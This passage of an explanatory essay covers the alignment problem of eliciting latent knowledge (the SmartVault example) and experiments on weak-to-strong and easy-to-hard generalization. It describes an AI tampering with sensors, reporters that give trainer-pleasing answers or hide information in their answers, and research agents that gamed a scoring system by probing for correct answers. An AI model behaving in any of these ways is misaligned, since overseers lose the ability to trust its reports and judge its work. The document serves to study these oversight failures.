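In the example, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. Its machinery can stop sophisticated robbers but is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system contains a predictor, a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show next, given the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and another model learns to predict their judgments. The system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video looks good.

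People can follow a simple action such as closing a door, but when the actions are too complicated to follow, they can judge them only by the predicted video. If a sequence of actions replaces the diamond with a convincing fake or feeds the camera a false picture, the video looks as good as one of a safe diamond. Because the system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good, it can choose tampering without aiming to deceive anyone.

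More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favor many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on them, because a more capable system may find ways to fool them too.

To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, and this is its latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, a part trained to answer questions using the predictor's internal computation. If the reporter honestly answered "Is the diamond still in the vault?", people could reject every plan for which the answer was no without having to understand how the tampering worked.

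The obvious way to train the reporter is on scenes people fully understand, such as ones in which a weak AI system operates the vault and any tampering is clumsy. Developers would then hope that the reporter also answers honestly about scenes people can't understand, which is the generalization assumption in its plainest form.

### Two reporters with the same score

To show how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by probabilities, so someone who observes some of them can infer the others. Real neural networks are messier, but a method meant to work for any predictor has to work for this one.

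The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches the predictor's points for the diamond and picks the matching value. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

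Suppose people ask both reporters whether the diamond is in the vault:

| Case | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Visible theft | A robber carrying the diamond away | No | No |
| Obvious tampering | Someone hanging a photo of the diamond over the lens, which later slips and reveals an empty pedestal | No | No |
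| Undetectable tampering | The diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly, and both reporters answer them correctly. The human simulator must give the last case the same answer as the first, because the two look the same on camera. Adding cases of undetectable tampering to the training data would make the problem worse, since people would label them "yes" and penalize the direct translator for correctly answering "no".

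### The answer the trainer will accept

Christiano had described a policy similar to the human simulator in his 2020 essay on inaccessible information. If a model predicts Alice's words, developers could reward it for giving plausible and consistent accounts of her thoughts. This rules out a model that gives no account, but it also rewards a policy that answers every question with whatever it expects will make the trainer happiest.

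If L(x, y) is the training loss for giving answer y to question x, this policy always gives

the y for which L(x, y) is smallest.

Christiano gave two reasons to take this policy seriously. First, a model that understands its training can predict L, because L depends only on things the trainers can observe. Second, swapping one question for another may require a simpler mechanism than putting an internal representation of Alice's thoughts into words. A weak model would be bad at guessing what pleases its trainers, but he expected the policy to score at least as well as honesty once models reach roughly human level.

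A policy that gives whatever answer pleases the trainer becomes a human simulator when the loss measures agreement with people's labels, because the pleasing answer is then whatever a person would have concluded. But if trainers sometimes find out the truth by other means, the same policy can give its best estimate on the questions they might check and a convincing answer on the rest. Better labels can therefore rule out a particular human simulator without ruling out the trainer-pleasing policy.

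### When the labels are wrong

The two reporters fit the training data equally well when every label is correct, but mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 100 of them wrong because they all miss the same trick. The human simulator reproduces their mistakes, so it matches all 10,000 labels. The direct translator matches only 9,900, and training counts its correct answers on the other 100 as errors. With a million cases and the same rate of mistakes, it would have 10,000 such errors.

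Christiano and colleagues note that if 10,000 cases were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable. They suggest several ways to get closer to that:

- Penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better.
- Have an AI critic point out how a label might be wrong, and drop the case if the person becomes unsure.
- Find the few labels that most affect how the reporter answers, and check or discard them.

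*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* then assumes that people make no mistakes. The tie remains even with perfect labels, so cleaning up the data alone can't solve the problem.

### What perfect assistants leave out

Christiano and colleagues develop their argument as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation where that method produces a bad reporter. The situation has to be plausible but can be unlikely. The failure must also be clear, meaning that the model understands a simple question and has the answer but gives a wrong one.

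The builder's first improvement is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the result. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that people could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and uses flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign of them and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. The operator knows about the tampering and labels the result correctly, so a reporter that simulates the observer is penalized.

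The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter can find any tampering that the predictor has recognized, and when the predictor has missed the tampering, the direct translator also gets the answer wrong. The two reporters therefore perform equally well again, until the vault's AI system uses an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

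The builder then has AI assistants teach people such facts, using debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling to train the assistants. Christiano and colleagues assume that these methods produce assistants that do science well and describe the results as honestly as their abilities and resources allow. This assumption rules out obfuscated arguments, wrong answers at the leaves and judges who fall for false claims.

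"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not assume that the assistants can discover everything the predictor has learned at about the cost of training the predictor. Gradient descent can keep any change that improves the predictions, whether or not anyone can explain it, but the assistants have to find knowledge that people can understand. For example, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but a future model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might cost far more to train than one that only predicts.

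Suppose the predictor costs $100 million to train, and it would cost $10 billion for assistants to discover and explain everything it uses. A developer who can spend only a little more than $100 million will get only part of the explanation. People can then label many more cases, but the bad reporter can simulate these better-informed people, so it matches the direct translator on every case they can label and gives a false answer when an attack depends on something the assistants couldn't afford to discover.

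If learning to predict takes fewer resources than learning to explain, people can't check the answers to some questions even with perfectly honest help. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample would fail if there were a good argument that groups of people doing science could learn whatever gradient descent learns, with similar resources. They present this gap in resources as plausible but don't claim to have shown that it exists.

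### Giving people the predictor's knowledge

The builder can try to avoid this cost difference by searching directly for what people would need to know. In imitative generalization, a computer searches for a change z to people's picture of the world that lets them predict the training data well. In simplified form, it looks for the z that maximizes

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

P(z) is how plausible people find the change in advance. The other term adds up how well they would predict each outcome yᵢ from the inputs xᵢ if they accepted the change and had AI help. People can't try out every z, so a model learns to predict how they would use it. The method is speculative, but Christiano and colleagues again assume it works.

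In a good case, z adds facts about transistors without changing people's ideas of diamonds and robbers, so people could recognize the transistor attack and label it. But the z that predicts best may have no variable for diamonds. This is ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things and categories a person or model uses to describe the world. People could use z to predict every pixel of the video without being able to tell which part of z, if any, represents the diamond.

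A model might describe everything in terms of atoms, or it might predict society from patterns that never refer to individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which a model's categories have no short description in human terms. They think language models may already do some of their processing with such categories.

They compare the situation to receiving the computer code that runs our universe. Working out that code might have taken civilization tens of thousands of years, but finding people and diamonds in it might take perhaps only a few. The right match might even seem obvious once found, but they want a procedure for recognizing the right match in any model, and they don't have one. If developers search only for a match that gives believable answers, they may find the human simulator again. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's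 short announcement of the work, describes this matching as the core difficulty.

| Who labels the cases | What the argument grants | Where the bad reporter can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| An observer | Correct labels on clear cases | Tampering the observer would miss |
| The person who operated the vault | Correct labels for that person's own tricks | Attacks that use facts nobody knows |
| People with AI assistants | Honest, capable assistants | Knowledge that costs too much to discover and explain |
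| People using the best predictive model | A successful search for that model | Cases where nobody can find the diamond in the model |

### Can a penalty favor the honest reporter?

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, developers might change the inductive bias instead. They could add a penalty to the training loss that is larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator.

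The simplest candidate is a penalty on complexity. The human simulator has to include everything people believe and how they reason, while the direct translator only has to match human concepts to the predictor's variables. But the translator might become more complex as the predictor grows, while the human simulator would not. Suppose the human simulator takes a billion numbers to specify, and the translator takes one number for every thousand variables in the predictor. The penalty then favors the translator only while the predictor has fewer than a trillion variables.

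Christiano and colleagues work through a case of this in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Their predictor tracks individual cells, while the people know only objects, such as a pattern that moves diagonally. The translator has to store each object cell by cell. The human simulator stores only how objects behave, which takes less space relative to the translator as the objects get larger.

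Penalizing computation looks more promising. The human simulator has to redo a person's reasoning for every question, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. But people could answer the training questions, so simulating their reasoning may take little computation. Translation may take a lot, since even looking up an answer in a predictor with ten trillion variables may mean combining a great many of them. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever choice of hard training questions could make the honest policy the one that needs the least computation.

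A related penalty applies when a reporter waits for later steps of the predictor's computation before answering. The predictor may compute that a robber takes the diamond long before it computes the final video, so an honest reporter could answer early. The breaker imagines a robber who first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, that is enough to determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A bad reporter can therefore answer before an honest one.

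Developers could also penalize reporters that work with many different predictors, because a translation depends on the details of one predictor, while the human simulator needs only the video. But a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever those details had changed.

The last penalty is for inconsistencies across many answers. Suppose people don't know that repeatedly accessing one part of a computer's memory corrupts the camera. When that memory is repeatedly accessed, there is a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely explanations.

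| When the memory access occurs | Tampering | Diamond safe | How the two are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | Independent |
| Human simulator | About 25% | About 25% | Almost never together |

If the human simulator's two events were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. People could notice that the events almost never occur together and penalize the reporter for it. A bad reporter could respond by looking for patterns that people would find suspicious and adjusting its answers to remove them. This takes extra computation, but perhaps much less than translating from a huge predictor. Christiano and colleagues call this counterargument "very far from watertight".

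None of the penalties is guaranteed to work, but several make it harder for a bad reporter to score well. Christiano and colleagues first thought the core difficulty was finding any penalty that favors the direct translator. By the end they were no longer sure whether the difficulty was fundamental or a series of technical problems with particular methods.

### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win, a proposal had to survive every counterexample the Center had listed so far, but it did not have to solve the problem. The Center found a new counterexample to each family of winners.

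One family of proposals required answers to change gradually. Suppose a robber gets a little faster on each attempt at putting up a screen that shows a false picture. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator suddenly switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there", although almost nothing about the theft has changed. A penalty on sudden switches would catch this. But the predictor might store facts as sentences, and adding "not" is a small internal change that reverses a sentence's meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then switch suddenly too.

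Another family of proposals rewarded a reporter if a second AI system could use its answers, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help, but a reporter can also hide information in answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The second system could learn to decode that information, and the reporter would earn its reward without telling people the truth.

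A third family started with a simple predictor, for which honesty might be the easiest policy, and then improved the predictor and reporter together in small steps. The Center notes that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model trained early to be honest will need only small updates to stay honest. Its counterexample is a predictor that gradually begins to use a completely different way of predicting. Translating the new method may take a large addition to the reporter, while simulating a person's answers takes a small one. The reporter could therefore end up honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

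Some proposals relied on a series of overseers, each more careful and better informed than the last. Let H(n) be the judgment of the nth overseer. Developers train a reporter on H(1) through H(N) and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. It may instead learn H(M), the judgment of an overseer beyond N who still misses some tampering. The reporter would then be more accurate than every overseer in the training data, and people might mistake it for an honest one.

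The Center also acknowledges that the problem might not arise. Its human simulator is a model that simulates people with the best AI assistance, who had help training those assistants, and so on. Such a simulator might be too slow or complicated for training to produce. It might also answer every question correctly, in which case simulating the overseers would be the same as telling the truth.

### Does a solution have to work in the worst case?

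The Center sets a strict standard. A method must work regardless of how the predictor works internally, and it must be competitive, meaning that building a system with it takes only slightly more resources than building the same system without it.

Christiano and colleagues want a worst-case solution because a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterward and leave no time to find another. Under this standard, one unlikely predictor is enough to defeat a method, so their counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator but not that it usually would. They consider it plausible that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter, since the predictor already represents what is going on and translating that may be the most natural way to answer.

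Without the worst-case requirement, the question becomes an empirical one about which reporters training tends to produce. Christiano and colleagues describe what they would do with a powerful model and little time to prepare. They would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if even one reporter flagged tampering. They thought this might work in simple cases but would almost certainly fail for large models that do their own learning and optimization internally.

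The requirement that a solution be competitive matters most for the case with AI assistants. If developers could spend $10 billion explaining a $100 million predictor, the assistants might catch up with it, and might also have time to find the part of an unfamiliar model that represents the diamond. But money alone wouldn't let them recognize the correct part, so dropping the requirement removes the cost objection and leaves part of the ontology problem unsolved.

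It also makes safety depend on whether developers are willing to pay for it. Christiano and colleagues worry that plans no one can understand might work so well that someone would use them despite the danger. Developers who spent a hundred times as much to understand their systems would need competitors to do the same, or governments to require it.

People who expect alignment to go well tend to reject one requirement or the other, according to Christiano and colleagues. Some expect models to answer honestly in practice. Others think people only need to build AI systems weak enough for debate and similar methods to supervise, and that those systems can help find a lasting solution. Neither position conflicts with the counterexamples. In 2021, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

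He and his colleagues also keep the problem narrow by asking for true answers to ordinary questions, such as whether people are alive and whether the camera shows what is really there. If AI systems could keep people safe and answer such questions honestly, people could take their time over harder questions about what they value. So neither vague questions nor disagreement about human values can explain a failure in the vault example.

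### The Center's theory in 2025 and 2026

The Alignment Research Center has since moved from training reporters to explaining why a network behaves as it does. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a new goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. Sampling means running the network on some inputs and assuming that it behaves similarly on the rest. This assumption may be badly wrong for a model that behaves well only when people can check it.

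*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, explains the alternative with the example of estimating whether numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 even counts and 480 odd ones, the total is 40.

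- Sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04.
- A mechanistic estimate starts with a reason to expect the two kinds to balance, and lets the checked numbers count only for themselves. It divides 40 by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000004.

The mechanistic estimate never assumes that unchecked cases resemble checked ones, so applying it to a trained model would not require the generalization assumption. It does require other assumptions. Here it assumes that one number's score gives no information about the scores of others, which nobody has proved. The Center is betting that when such an assumption fails, researchers can find the reason and add it to the estimate.

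The Center hopes to watch a model during training, record the structure that forms inside it, and use that structure to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate, without having to wait for a catastrophic output to appear in testing.

So far, the results concern much simpler networks. The Alignment Research Center has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, more efficiently than sampling when the network's weights are random. But *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) leaves several problems open, including very deep networks, narrow networks and inputs known only from examples. It describes trained networks as a key challenge, and a network trained to deceive would be at least as hard. The Center has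 also started a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the program closest to the diamond example, would test whether an output looks good for the right reasons. In the vault, it would distinguish a video that shows a diamond because the diamond is there from one that shows it because of tampering. The Center's researcher writes that nobody has turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner".

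*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the Center's returning executive director, divides the program into two bets. He considers it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. The second bet concerns the same difference in resources needed that separated the predictor from the assistants in 2021, but the Center now hopes gradient descent can find the explanations too.

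He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that the Center achieves its most ambitious goals in time. If the program is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that the Center will find out within six to twelve months.

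## How far do models generalize from questions people can judge to questions they cannot?

Worst-case arguments show only what training could produce, so researchers run experiments, which can show what it tends to produce. Nobody can grade a model on questions without known answers, so researchers use questions whose answers they know and hide those answers from the overseer. In some experiments, the overseer labels every question and gets many wrong. In others, researchers train the model only on easy questions and then test it on hard ones.

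### Strong students with weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human overseer and a larger one in place of a superhuman model. They worked at OpenAI and first released their results in December 2023. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers. This model, the weak supervisor, still made many mistakes.
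2. The weak supervisor labeled new questions, and they trained a large model, the student, on its labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, which shows roughly what the student could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5 of the gap. The score would be 0 if the student copied its supervisor exactly, mistakes included, and 1 if it matched the ceiling model despite the bad labels. Any score above 0 is weak-to-strong generalization.

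Burns and colleagues had reason to expect scores above 0, because a large model has already learned a great deal in its first stage of training. The labels only have to indicate which of its existing abilities people want it to use, rather than teach it the task.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on finding the best first move in chess puzzles, and on reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

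| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | With a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rose | Reinforcing the student's confident predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Fell | Training a chain of ever larger models |
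| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | No clear gain | Extra training on the conversations without the ratings |

The method that helped with language questions adds a term to the training loss that reinforces the student's confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. In some other cases, such as when the supervisor was nearly as capable as the student, it had little effect or made results worse.

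In the chain of models, the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which then labels questions for a still larger one. Recursive reward modeling rests on a similar hope, that each system can help supervise the next. The chain worked well for chess, helped only slightly in early tests on language questions, and didn't help with reward modeling at all.

The weak results on reward modeling are the most worrying for oversight, because RLHF depends on this task. Extra training on the conversations raised the share of the performance gap recovered by only 10 to 20 percentage points. Even full recovery would show only that the student was good at predicting raters' preferences, since those preferences served as the "correct" answers. The raters may have preferred a false answer.

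### Which mistakes does the student copy?

The gap recovered is an average, so it doesn't show which mistakes the student corrected. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, the supervisor gets 600 right, the student 750 and the ceiling model 900. The supervisor makes 400 mistakes and the student 250. The student may have corrected a little over a third of every kind of mistake. Or, if 150 of the supervisor's mistakes were careless and the other 250 followed a pattern, it may have corrected all the careless ones and copied the rest. The gap recovered is 0.5 in both cases, but in the second the student behaves like a human simulator on the questions where the supervisor is consistently wrong.

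Burns and colleagues found that their students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a student that answers all of them correctly will agree with it on 60%. The actual students agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. They began to fit the supervisors' mistakes before finishing one pass through the training data. Stopping training at the best moment would have improved the results considerably, but choosing that moment required the correct answers.

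Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, even though they have more capacity to memorize their supervisors' mistakes. This is good news if it continues, because it suggests that correct answers are easier for a capable model to learn than its supervisor's errors.

Theoretical work partly explains when students can improve on their teachers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on the student's error and finds that the main obstacles are a poor teacher and too much training on the teacher's labels. For tasks with numerical outputs, it also proves that under certain assumptions a student beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. Without those assumptions, the student might disagree because it is worse than its teacher.

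### Will models imitate people more easily?

Burns and colleagues were most concerned that imitating the supervisor may be easier in the real problem than in their experiment. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. If people train such a model on their own labels, it may simply reproduce their judgments. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at imitating small language models. They may have ignored their supervisors' mistakes partly because those mistakes were unfamiliar, in which case the results would be too optimistic.

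In the experiment, the student can either answer correctly or imitate its supervisor, as the human simulator does. But the experiment may make imitation unusually hard, so the finding that larger students copied their supervisors less could reverse when the supervisor is human.

Burns and colleagues also worried that their models had already seen many of the tasks. Simple science questions, for example, appear all over the internet, often with the answers. The knowledge people most want from a superhuman model may be something nobody has written down, which may make it harder to elicit.

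They tested this second concern with images. They started with models that had learned from unlabeled pictures and so could not have seen the correct labels. They then trained a simple classifier on top of these models, using labels from AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. The students recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap, so weak-to-strong generalization doesn't depend entirely on having seen the answers before. But the image models hadn't learned to imitate AlexNet, so this test doesn't address the main concern.

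### AI agents search for better methods

Researchers have since used AI agents to search for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe nine agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The agents' task was to train a 4-billion-parameter model using labels from a half-billion-parameter model.

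On a dataset of preferences between chat answers, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. With the earlier methods, weak-to-strong generalization on human preferences was again poor, even though the models were different from and much newer than the ones Burns and colleagues used.

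The 0.97 needs some caution, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They found several ways to exploit this:

- They trained many models that differed only in their random starting point, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next.
- They changed one prediction, submitted again and watched whether the score rose, which told them the correct answer to that question.
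- On programming tasks, they ran the code to see whether it worked, and so needed neither the supervisor's labels nor the student's knowledge.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Burns and colleagues had guarded against a milder version of the problem by setting aside their largest model and about half of their language tasks while developing their methods.

As a fairer test, the researchers tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming data that the agents had never used in their search, changing only numerical settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, apparently because it relied on guesses the student made before training, which were much worse for code.

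Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models, but it improved the large model's result by only half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they asked the large model for its preferences in too simple a way, and they had not yet tried alternatives. In a later study on a different task, reducing failures such as deception and flattery, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

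The agents could improve quickly because they could see a score for how close each attempt came to the correct answers. No such score exists for questions that people cannot check. The researchers hope that a sufficiently general method, once found, could be applied to those questions too. That hope depends on the same generalization assumption, applied to the training method as well as the model.

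### From easy questions to hard ones

Overseers don't have to label questions they often get wrong. They could train a model only on questions they can judge well, and hope that it also gives its best answers to harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much this loses compared with training on correctly labeled hard questions. Their measure uses three accuracies, all on hard questions:

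(easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained).

An "untrained" model here is one that has had its general training but has seen no examples of the task. Suppose such a model gets 50% of the hard questions right, 57% after seeing easy examples, and 60% after seeing hard ones instead. The gain from the easy examples is then (57 − 50) / (60 − 50) = 0.7 of the gain from the hard ones.

The questions ranged from elementary-school science to college physics, and included trivia and word problems. In most tests, easy training achieved between 70% and 100% of what hard training did. Often the researchers gave the model only about ten worked examples in its prompt. Even third-grade science questions helped with college science, achieving 57% of what hard training did, compared with 74% for eighth-grade questions.

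Training on easy questions can even work better than training on hard ones. Hase and colleagues found that if hard questions cost twice as much to label, spending a fixed budget on easy questions more often gave better results. They also added errors to the labels on high-school and college science questions. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, the model did better on hard questions if it trained on the easy ones.

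A few easy examples may lead a model to apply knowledge it already has, whatever the difficulty of the question. It might learn "give the true answer", which means the same for third-grade and college questions. To test whether the examples merely showed the model the format of the task, researchers also tried trivially simple questions in the same format. The model's performance depended on how difficult the examples were, so format wasn't the whole explanation.

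Hase and colleagues trained models to answer questions. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) thought models trained to judge answers might generalize further, since judging is often easier than producing. They trained reward models on the three easier levels of a set of competition mathematics problems, then used them to judge solutions at the two harder levels. When a model wrote many solutions to each problem, a vote weighted by the reward model's scores picked the correct answer more often than a simple majority vote, and the advantage was larger on hard problems.

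The result suggests that a reward model can keep supplying a useful signal on problems harder than the ones people labeled. The result also held for programming. A 34-billion-parameter model fully solved 3.3% of interview-level problems with a single attempt, and 10.7% when a reward model trained on introductory problems chose among 16 attempts.

Using the reward model for further training worked less well than the headline result suggests. A model trained this way solved 34.0% of 500 test problems, while the best earlier model, trained on all five levels, had solved 33.0%. The percentages for each level make it possible to work out where the improvement came from:

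| Problems | Solved before reinforcement learning | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 238 easy ones | 105 | 128 |
| 262 hard ones | 39 | 42 |

After training, the model solved 23 more easy problems but only three more hard ones. Another method that trained on easy problems alone ended with the same scores, so there is no sign that the reward model's judgments on hard problems helped in this case. With a different training dataset, the number of hard problems solved rose from 32 to 39, a more encouraging but still modest gain.

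### Why do the studies disagree?

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They ranked questions by how often thousands of language models had failed them. Their formula gives a model with ability θ the following chance of answering a question with difficulty β:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

This is the formula that reward models use, with ability and difficulty in place of the two scores, so a one-point advantage again gives about a 73% chance of a correct answer. The researchers fitted the abilities and difficulties together, so a question counts as hard if capable models get it wrong, not merely if many weak ones do.

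They then divided each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group and tested it on the others. Training usually helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and with a large gap the model sometimes did worse than it had without the extra training. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

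The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Hase and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a question hard | Mostly human measures, such as school grade | The dataset's own difficulty levels | Failures by many language models |
| Main models | A 70-billion-parameter model without instruction training | Mathematics models with 7 and 34 billion parameters | Models with instruction training, up to 14 billion parameters |
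| Training | About ten examples in a prompt, or light training on 160 | Full training of answering and reward models | Full training, five passes through one group |
| Main comparison | Training on hard questions | Majority voting, or training on all levels | No further training |

Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to how the earlier studies measured difficulty. Questions that are hard for people are often not hard for models. In one set of mathematics problems, the number of steps in the solution was almost unrelated to how often models failed. A test set that looks hard to people may therefore contain many questions that are easy for models, and a model could do well on such a set without generalizing far. Kordi and colleagues also divided questions into ten difficulty groups instead of two or three, which let them test larger gaps in difficulty.

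The choice of comparison probably matters too, because the measure Hase and colleagues used can be high even when training barely helps. If a model scores 50% untrained, 50.7% after easy training and 51% after hard training, the measure is again 0.7. Kordi and colleagues would report the same result as a gain of 0.7 percentage points and conclude that little generalized. Their models had already been trained to follow instructions, so easy examples may have had less ability left to bring out. Full training on a small group of questions might also damage abilities that a few examples in a prompt would leave intact.

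Each way of measuring difficulty has a weakness for the argument about oversight, but human difficulty seems more relevant because the boundary of what overseers can judge depends on people. On questions that are hard for people but easy for a model, the model could tell its overseers something they could not easily work out themselves. If most models fail a question and a model trained on easy questions also gets it wrong, the most likely reason is that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, in which case making it more honest would not help.

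That explanation doesn't cover every result. Where training pushed a model below its earlier score, the model stopped answering questions it had been able to answer. Both studies also found that generalization weakens as the gap widens. An overseer who can judge only third-grade science answers should therefore expect less from a model on college questions than one who can judge eighth-grade answers, which is a practical reason to keep making overseers stronger.

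### Other fields and other difficulties

A model might generalize from one field to another, as well as from easy to hard algebra. Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed training models in fields where the problems are hard but the answers are easy to judge, then relying on them in fields where the answers are hard to judge.

Mathematics is an obvious subject to train on, because a computer can check a formal proof however difficult it was to find. A model could train on problems as hard as any it will face and receive a correct score every time. Developers could then ask it whether a research plan is sound or whether a policy will work. The model would have to generalize to a different subject, but not to harder problems.

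Training a model in a field where answers can be checked, such as mathematics, replaces the assumption that it generalizes from easy to hard questions with the assumption that it generalizes across fields. Harder questions in the same field have the same standard for a good answer, though applying it takes more skill, while in another field the standard itself may change. A model trained on proofs could learn to reason carefully and report what it finds, which would be useful in any field. It could also learn to produce whatever passes the checker. Both habits score perfectly in mathematics, but the second becomes dangerous when the checker is a person who can be fooled.

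### Test beds that separate the rules

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) presents 69 tests of this kind of generalization. Each test trains a reward model on one set of questions and tries it on a different set. The reward model must pick which of two responses better follows an instruction, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The results looked excellent at first. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to judge answers about Python programming picked the better answer about American history 84% of the time. After training on easy visual-pattern puzzles, it chose the correct answer to much harder ones 75% of the time.

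Clymer and colleagues then showed that these figures were misleading. Good answers tend to look like ordinary text from the internet, and bad ones often look a little odd. A reward model that gives ordinary-looking text higher scores will therefore seem to work for both Python and history. To separate this rule from the intended one, they wrote cases where the two conflict. For example, an instruction might ask for an animal that barks, forbid capital letters, and mention that a reply in capitals would earn $100. A lowercase reply follows the instruction, but a person who wanted the money might use capitals. Reward models often failed on cases like this, giving higher scores to the response that a typical person on the internet might write.

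This is the same result as in CoinRun, but with language models. In the tests on Python and history, the rules "prefer the response that follows the instruction" and "prefer the response that looks ordinary" mostly favored the same response, so high accuracy in a distant field gave little evidence about which rule the model had learned.

Clymer and colleagues collected the 15 hardest tests into a benchmark. Methods that use a model's internal representations did better than ordinary training, but still scored near or below chance on six of the 15 tests. The benchmark can only detect rival rules that its designers thought of.

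*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) deals with the situation in the diamond vault. A system tampers with measurements when it makes them look good without producing the result they are meant to measure. The benchmarks test whether a method can tell good results from faked ones. The paper recommends testing any technique for controlling generalization on such cases. It also recommends further benchmarks and experiments that train a system to act, rather than only to classify examples.

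### When training teaches a model to convince

The studies so far mostly test whether good labels on some questions produce good answers to others. In ordinary RLHF, people's mistakes also affect what the model learns. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at its task or only better at winning approval in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

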